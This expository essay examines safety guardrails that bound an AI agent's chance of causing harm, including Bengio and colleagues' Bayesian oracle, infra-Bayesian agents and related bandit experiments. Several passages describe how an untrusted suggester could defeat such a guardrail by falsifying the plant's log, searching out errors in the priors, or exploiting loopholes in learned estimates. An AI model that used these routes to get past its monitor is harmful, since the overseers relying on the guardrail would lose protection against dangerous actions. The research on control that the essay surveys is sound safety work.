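Under the minimax rule, the agent compares each action's worst case, 0.94 with 0.90, and opens the valve. But if the pressure stays normal, opening is worse by 0.03. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) contrasts minimax with Peter Walley's rule, under which an agent prefers one action to another only if the first does at least as well under every prior. Walley's rule often leaves two actions unranked. That is awkward for most decision-makers, but an agent with a fallback can use the fallback. The sentence at the start of this section follows Walley's rule, so it is the stricter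 test.

### A committee with one right member

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) show in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* how an agent could assemble such a set from its own evidence. They adopt the world model, safety specification and verifier of the guaranteed-safe-AI framework, and look for an upper limit on the chance of harm when nobody knows the true theory of the world. A theory here is a complete account of how the observations arise, and the prior gives a weight to each theory on a possibly infinite list.

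Suppose the ten members of a committee hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Nine put the chance of a burst at 0.001 and the tenth puts it at 0.30. The average is 0.031, low enough to open the valve, which is a bad mistake if the tenth member is right. An agent that acts on the highest estimate can't make this mistake, because the right member's estimate is never higher than that.

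A large enough set of hypotheses will always include one that predicts disaster, so the agent needs a way to decide which predictions to take seriously. Bengio and colleagues use each hypothesis's posterior weight, which is its weight after updating on the evidence. They prove one result for independent data and another for data of any kind.

With independent observations from one fixed distribution, the posterior weight of the true theory approaches 1, provided that its prior weight was above zero. The agent picks the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted chance of harm. Write *c* for this cautious theory, *t* for the true one, *w* for a theory's weight and *h* for the chance of harm it predicts. Once the true theory has the largest weight,

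*w*(*t*) *h*(*c*) ≥ *w*(*c*) *h*(*c*) ≥ *w*(*t*) *h*(*t*)

The first step holds because no weight is larger than *w*(*t*), and the second because *c* has the highest product. Dividing by *w*(*t*) gives *h*(*c*) ≥ *h*(*t*), so from then on the cautious theory's estimate of the chance of harm is never too low.

The owner can't tell from the result when that point has come. The earlier prior gave weight 0.999 to a burst rate of 0.001 and weight 0.001 to the true rate of 0.05. The products of weight and burst rate start at about 0.001 and 0.00005, so the agent picks the wrong theory and understates the chance of a burst by a factor of 50. Each clean opening widens the gap, and only a burst can reverse the order, so an owner who can't survive the first burst gets no protection from the result.

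### How far the true theory can fall

The result for data of any kind relies on the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. It doesn't require the true theory to outweigh the others.

The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's weight. Suppose the prior gives weight 1/2 to each of two burst rates, 0.10 and 0.30, and 0.10 is correct. The reciprocal starts at 2, and the prior's overall probability of a burst is 0.20.

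- After a burst, the true theory's weight is 0.5 × 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.25, and the reciprocal is 4.
- After a clean opening, the weight is 0.5 × 0.90 / 0.80 = 0.5625, and the reciprocal is 1.78.

Bursts really happen 10% of the time, so the average reciprocal after one opening is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1.78 = 2, the same as before. In general, the reciprocal never rises on average, so, like the gambler's fortune in the betting test, it has at most a 1/20 chance of ever growing twentyfold, which would mean the weight had fallen to 5% of its starting value.

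This probability is calculated under the true theory, whereas in Dawid's theorem the prior assigns probability 1 to its own calibration, whether or not it fits the world.

Bengio and colleagues show by example that the limit can't be much tighter. Suppose a rival theory gives a 100% probability to a gauge reading high on the first day, while the true theory gives it 5%. If the gauge reads high, which happens one time in twenty, the true theory's odds against its rival fall by a factor of 20 and never recover, because the two theories make the same predictions from the second day on.

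The agent can now decide whose warnings count.

1. Rank the theories by posterior weight.
2. Keep a theory if it has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it.
3. Find the highest chance of harm that any of the kept theories gives to the proposed action in the current situation.
4. Reject the action if this figure is above the permitted limit.

If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent always keeps the true theory. As long as it does, the figure in step 3 is at least the true chance of harm.

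With 1,024 equally likely theories and a failure allowance of 5%, α must be below 0.05 / 1,024, or about 0.00005. A theory with a weight of only one in 20,000 can therefore block an action.

The 5% chance of failure covers all times and situations together. The guarantee can fail only if the agent drops the true theory, which depends on the evidence so far, not on the situation in which someone proposes an action. A suggester can therefore choose the worst of ten thousand situations without raising the chance of failure. A cap on steering, such as a quantilizer's, allows harm to increase by some factor, but this bound needs no such factor.

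This agent needs a longer record than the zero-failure test does. Suppose the 1,024 theories are burst rates spaced evenly from 0 to 1. After 59 clean openings, the zero-failure test supports opening the valve, but this agent still keeps theories with rates well above 0.05. It needs about 150 clean openings to drop them all. An allowance of 5% is also far too large for the tank, where the break-even probability is one in a million. Reducing the allowance to one in a million would require an α of about one in a billion.

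### What the list has to contain

The bound also requires the true theory to be on the list with a known minimum weight, since otherwise nobody can choose α. In an example adapted from the paper, the true theory is missing: an event happens half the time, but the prior includes only the rates 0.4 and 0.6, with equal weight. For a 5% allowance, α is just under 0.025. Once the record has ten more days without the event than with it, the agent drops the rate of 0.6 and reports a maximum of 0.4, which is too low. This is certain to happen eventually, because the difference between the two counts is a random walk. The posterior never settles, and in the long run it comes arbitrarily close to certainty about each wrong rate in turn.

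With an untrusted suggester, the true theory may have to describe the suggester as well as the pipes. In the paper's illustration, a theory describes both how the world responds to actions and the policy that produced the data. Suppose the suggester can detect hairline cracks that the plant's sensors miss, and proposes opening the valve only when there is a crack. A theory in which the proposals are unrelated to cracks is then false, even if it describes pipes correctly in general. The true theory has to include the suggester's information and how it affects the proposals, which is much harder to write down than a burst rate.

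### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their method on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, with unknown rewards. Their bandit has ten arms. Each arm has a visible list of ten features, each 0 or 1, and a hidden list of the same length determines which features count toward the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that count, and each actual reward is that average plus random noise. The agent starts with equal weight on all 1,024 possible hidden lists.

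If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The researchers set the threshold near the average reward of a typical best arm, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. The agent plays for up to 25 rounds, choosing arms at random but favouring those it expects to give high rewards. A guardrail forbids any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a limit. The episode also ends if the guardrail forbids all ten arms.

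The researchers compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes.

| Guardrail | How it estimates the chance of an explosion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True theory | Uses the hidden list, as no real agent could | Almost no deaths when the limit is low, many when it is 0.1 |
| Average | Averages over all theories by posterior weight | No deaths at low limits, frequent deaths at higher ones |
| Independent-data rule | Uses the theory with the highest product of weight and harm | Very cautious, although its assumptions don't hold here |
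| Worst case, small α | Takes the maximum over many theories | Few deaths and little reward, because it rejects almost everything |
| Worst case, α near 1 | Takes the maximum over few theories | Rarely rejects an arm, and deaths are frequent |

The last two rows show the same guardrail with different settings. For middling values of α, it did about as well as the average, sometimes with fewer deaths and sometimes with more. Allowing more risk raised the reward until early deaths began to lower it. A limit of 0.1 was unsafe even for the guardrail with access to the truth, because an agent that takes a 10% risk of death in each of 25 rounds has a 93% chance of dying.

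The guarantee is meaningful only when α is below 1/1,024, close to the end of the range where the guardrail rejects nearly everything. For larger α, the estimates were still at least as high as the true chance of an explosion much more often than the theory guarantees. But when that chance was 0.5, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated it, and most of its overestimates were for safer arms. Checking only how often the estimates were high enough would therefore have missed the errors that matter most.

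### A log that someone has tampered with

The agent has so far learned from accurate records, but a suggester might be able to falsify the plant's log. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory about whether harm *occurs* with one about whether the log *records* harm. While the log is accurate, both theories predict the same observations, so the evidence doesn't change their relative weight. If α is small enough, the agent very probably keeps both. If tampering is also harmful under the theory about real harm, the agent can reject the first attempt to tamper.

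The agent may not be able to reject later attempts to falsify the log. Suppose the two theories start with equal weight and someone erases a burst from the log. The theory about records predicted the entry that appeared, while the theory about real harm gave it a probability of, say, 1%. Each falsified entry then reduces the odds of the correct theory by a factor of 100. After three, its weight is about one in a million, and an agent with α = 0.00005 drops it. From then on, the agent treats a burst that nobody records as harmless.

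A realistic list of theories is too large for exact calculation, so Bengio and colleagues expect developers to train a neural network to estimate the weights and search for the worst plausible theory. They leave open how to ensure that the agent proposing actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in this estimate. For a list of 1,024 burst rates, a computer can easily do the exact calculation, and a formal proof would close the loopholes. But if a network decides which theories belong in the set, its mistakes carry over into the proof.

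Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) offer a partial answer in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They propose training a predictor to approximate the posterior on a fixed body of data, without rewarding it for the effects of its predictions. A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the probability of harm too much compared with saying nothing. They argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that training is unlikely to produce this pattern by accident. Their theorem shows that the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most the share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar errors, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Neither number is directly computable in practice.

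This argument doesn't cover the valve, because a single underestimate is enough to burst a pipe. It also measures danger by the posterior rather than by actual outcomes. The researchers leave open whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards and whether someone might have designed the prior to cause harm. The proposal therefore protects against a predictor that departs from its prior, but not against a bad prior.

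### Hypotheses that leave something open

The oracle's guarantees require a theory that is right in every detail, and its list is unlikely to contain one if the world includes other agents as complex as the predictor. Infra-Bayesianism, an approach developed by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy and others, weakens this requirement by allowing incomplete hypotheses. One such hypothesis is that the chance of a burst is at most 0.04 every morning. This can be true whether or not bursts depend on the weather, the forecast or the suggester. The agent judges each action by its worst case under the hypothesis.

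Such a set can include even the opponent who makes it snow whenever the forecast is below one half. No prior predicts that opponent correctly. The hypothesis that the chance of snow may be anything from 0 to 1 every day is true whatever the opponent does, but it gives the agent no information about snow.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) studies how an agent can learn which incomplete hypothesis is true. In each round the agent picks an arm, and an adversary then picks any distribution of outcomes that the true hypothesis allows for that arm. The agent's target is the highest expected payoff it could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. If the true hypothesis is the one about 0.04 and leaving the valve shut gives 0.95, the target is 0.96 per opening.

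When the rewards and the limits on outcomes are linear, Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient algorithm whose total shortfall over *T* rounds grows roughly as √*T*. The average shortfall per round is therefore about ten times smaller over a hundred times as many rounds, and no method can do much better. But several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist. The true hypothesis still has to be in the class that the agent considers. The agent also learns by experiment, and a simpler version of the algorithm deliberately tries any arm for which its current estimate allows no possible outcome. This is unsafe if the arm controls a valve that could destroy the plant.

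In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent of this kind and measured how much reward it lost by being cautious. One of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other does so with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the better arm also has some chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probability to being in a risky world and prepared for the worst. The Bayesian agents in the table chose whichever arm had the higher expected reward. Regret is how much less reward an agent gets than it would by following the best policy for the world it is in.

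| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent matched a Bayesian with the correct prior and did far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian's, equal to the regret from choosing the worse arm 99 times. If no run had more than one catastrophe, avoiding them prevented an average loss of about 15 per run (1.5% of 1,000), less than half the loss caused by the agent's caution. In those worlds, the caution would reduce total losses only if each catastrophe caused a loss of more than about 2,600.

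In another test, the chance of a reward could change arbitrarily at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for one arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other. The agent always chose the second arm and never learned from the results. Aryal and colleagues defend this because an adversary could make the first arm look good and then lower its payoff once the agent switched. At the plant, if the set allows a burst chance of up to 0.08 on any morning regardless of the past, the agent won't open the valve even after a thousand openings without a burst.

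Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, also make an agent cautious, but they use a single prior instead of worst cases over a set. The prior allows for a reward far below any that really occurs. An agent used to rewards near 1 then has little to gain from trying something new and much to lose, and it hands control to a trusted mentor when its expected value falls to −1. In a simplified case with one decision and a lowest reward of −1,000, a 0.2% chance of that reward is enough to trigger the handover. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent, while acting on its own, never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has done so. This approach needs a safe mentor who is always available, and it still assumes that the prior gives some weight to the true environment.

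### When an observation makes the agent refuse

With a set of priors, new information can make an agent less certain. Suppose pipes burst on exactly 4% of mornings and a gauge reads high on half of all mornings, but nobody knows how the two are related. Before checking the gauge, the agent can prove that opening the valve is worth 0.96. If the gauge reads high, the chance of a burst could be anything from 0 to 0.08, because none or all of the bursts might fall on mornings with high readings. The worst case is now 0.92, so the agent leaves the valve shut. A low reading has the same effect.

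The agent would therefore open the valve if it didn't look at the gauge, but refuse to open it if it looked, whatever the reading. Grünwald and Halpern explain this kind of inconsistency as a switch between two games against an opponent who chooses the distribution. If the opponent must choose before the gauge gives its reading, it can't concentrate bursts on both kinds of morning at once, and ignoring the gauge guarantees 0.96. If the opponent chooses after seeing the reading, the right figure is 0.92. A suggester that can see the gauge and influence the pipes is an opponent of the second kind.

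The builders can remove the inconsistency by making the set rectangular, meaning it contains every combination of its members' predictions for the different readings. Here the set would have to include a member that gives a burst chance of 0.08 after both high and low readings. Opening then has a worst case of 0.92 both before and after the agent sees the reading, so the agent is consistent but never opens the valve.

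Grünwald and Halpern also extend calibration to sets of probabilities. An updating rule may produce the same set after several different observations. The rule is calibrated if each set it produces contains exactly the probabilities that the original set allows given that one of those observations occurred. In the gauge example, ordinary updating gives "0 to 0.08" every morning, but the chance over all mornings is known to be 0.04, so it isn't calibrated. A rule that ignores the gauge is calibrated because it gives 0.04 every morning.

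A rule can meet this condition without being informative. Suppose a sensor always shows correctly whether the pipe is about to burst, but nobody knows how often bursts happen. A rule that ignores the sensor and gives the probability of a burst as "anything from 0 to 1" every day is calibrated, although reading the sensor would settle the question. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) calls plain calibration for sets "a very weak notion". Höltgen's interval forecasts have the same weakness. Grünwald and Halpern therefore ask for sharp calibration, which means that the rule is calibrated and no other calibrated rule gives smaller sets. They prove that ordinary updating is sharply calibrated if the original set is rectangular and contains every weighted average of its members.

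But sharp calibration only compares the announced sets with the original set, without checking either against the pipes' true burst chance. If the builders start with burst chances between 0 and 0.04 and the true chance is 0.10, an agent whose updates are perfectly sharp can still open a valve it should leave shut.

### Choosing the set

The builders could base the set on a record by including every burst chance up to the 95% confidence limit. The agent then opens the valve after 59 clean openings, as in the zero-failure test, because the proof is equivalent to that test. Using a set doesn't reduce the evidence the owner needs, and the proof again depends on future openings resembling those in the record.

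Even after 10,000 openings of the tank without a rupture, the set still includes every chance of rupture up to 0.0003. At that rate the expected loss is 15 units of utility, against a gain of 0.05, so no suggester can prove that opening is worthwhile. To make the proof possible, builders have to exclude every chance above one in a million, which the record does not justify. They would need the same physical arguments, joint tests and expert judgments as they would to defend a single prior.

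A set still helps with the valve, because the builders can use one that goes up to 0.04 and need only show that it contains the true chance, rather than defend a single figure such as 0.001. It helps much less with the tank, because a set wide enough to be safe from mistakes will almost certainly include a chance above one in a million.

The owner can test the builders' judgment by checking whether their earlier sets contained the true values, once those are known. If 59 independent sets all contained the truth, the owner can be 95% confident that the builders miss it less than 5% of the time. The owner should also check how many worthwhile actions those sets would have approved, because builders who always give the full range from 0 to 1 will never miss the truth.

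The builders also have to finalize the set of priors before they see the proposals. Otherwise, if the agent rejects everything, they may get frustrated and remove whichever prior blocked the latest promising idea. If the suggester found that idea by searching for errors in the priors, the one they remove may be the only one in the set that was right.
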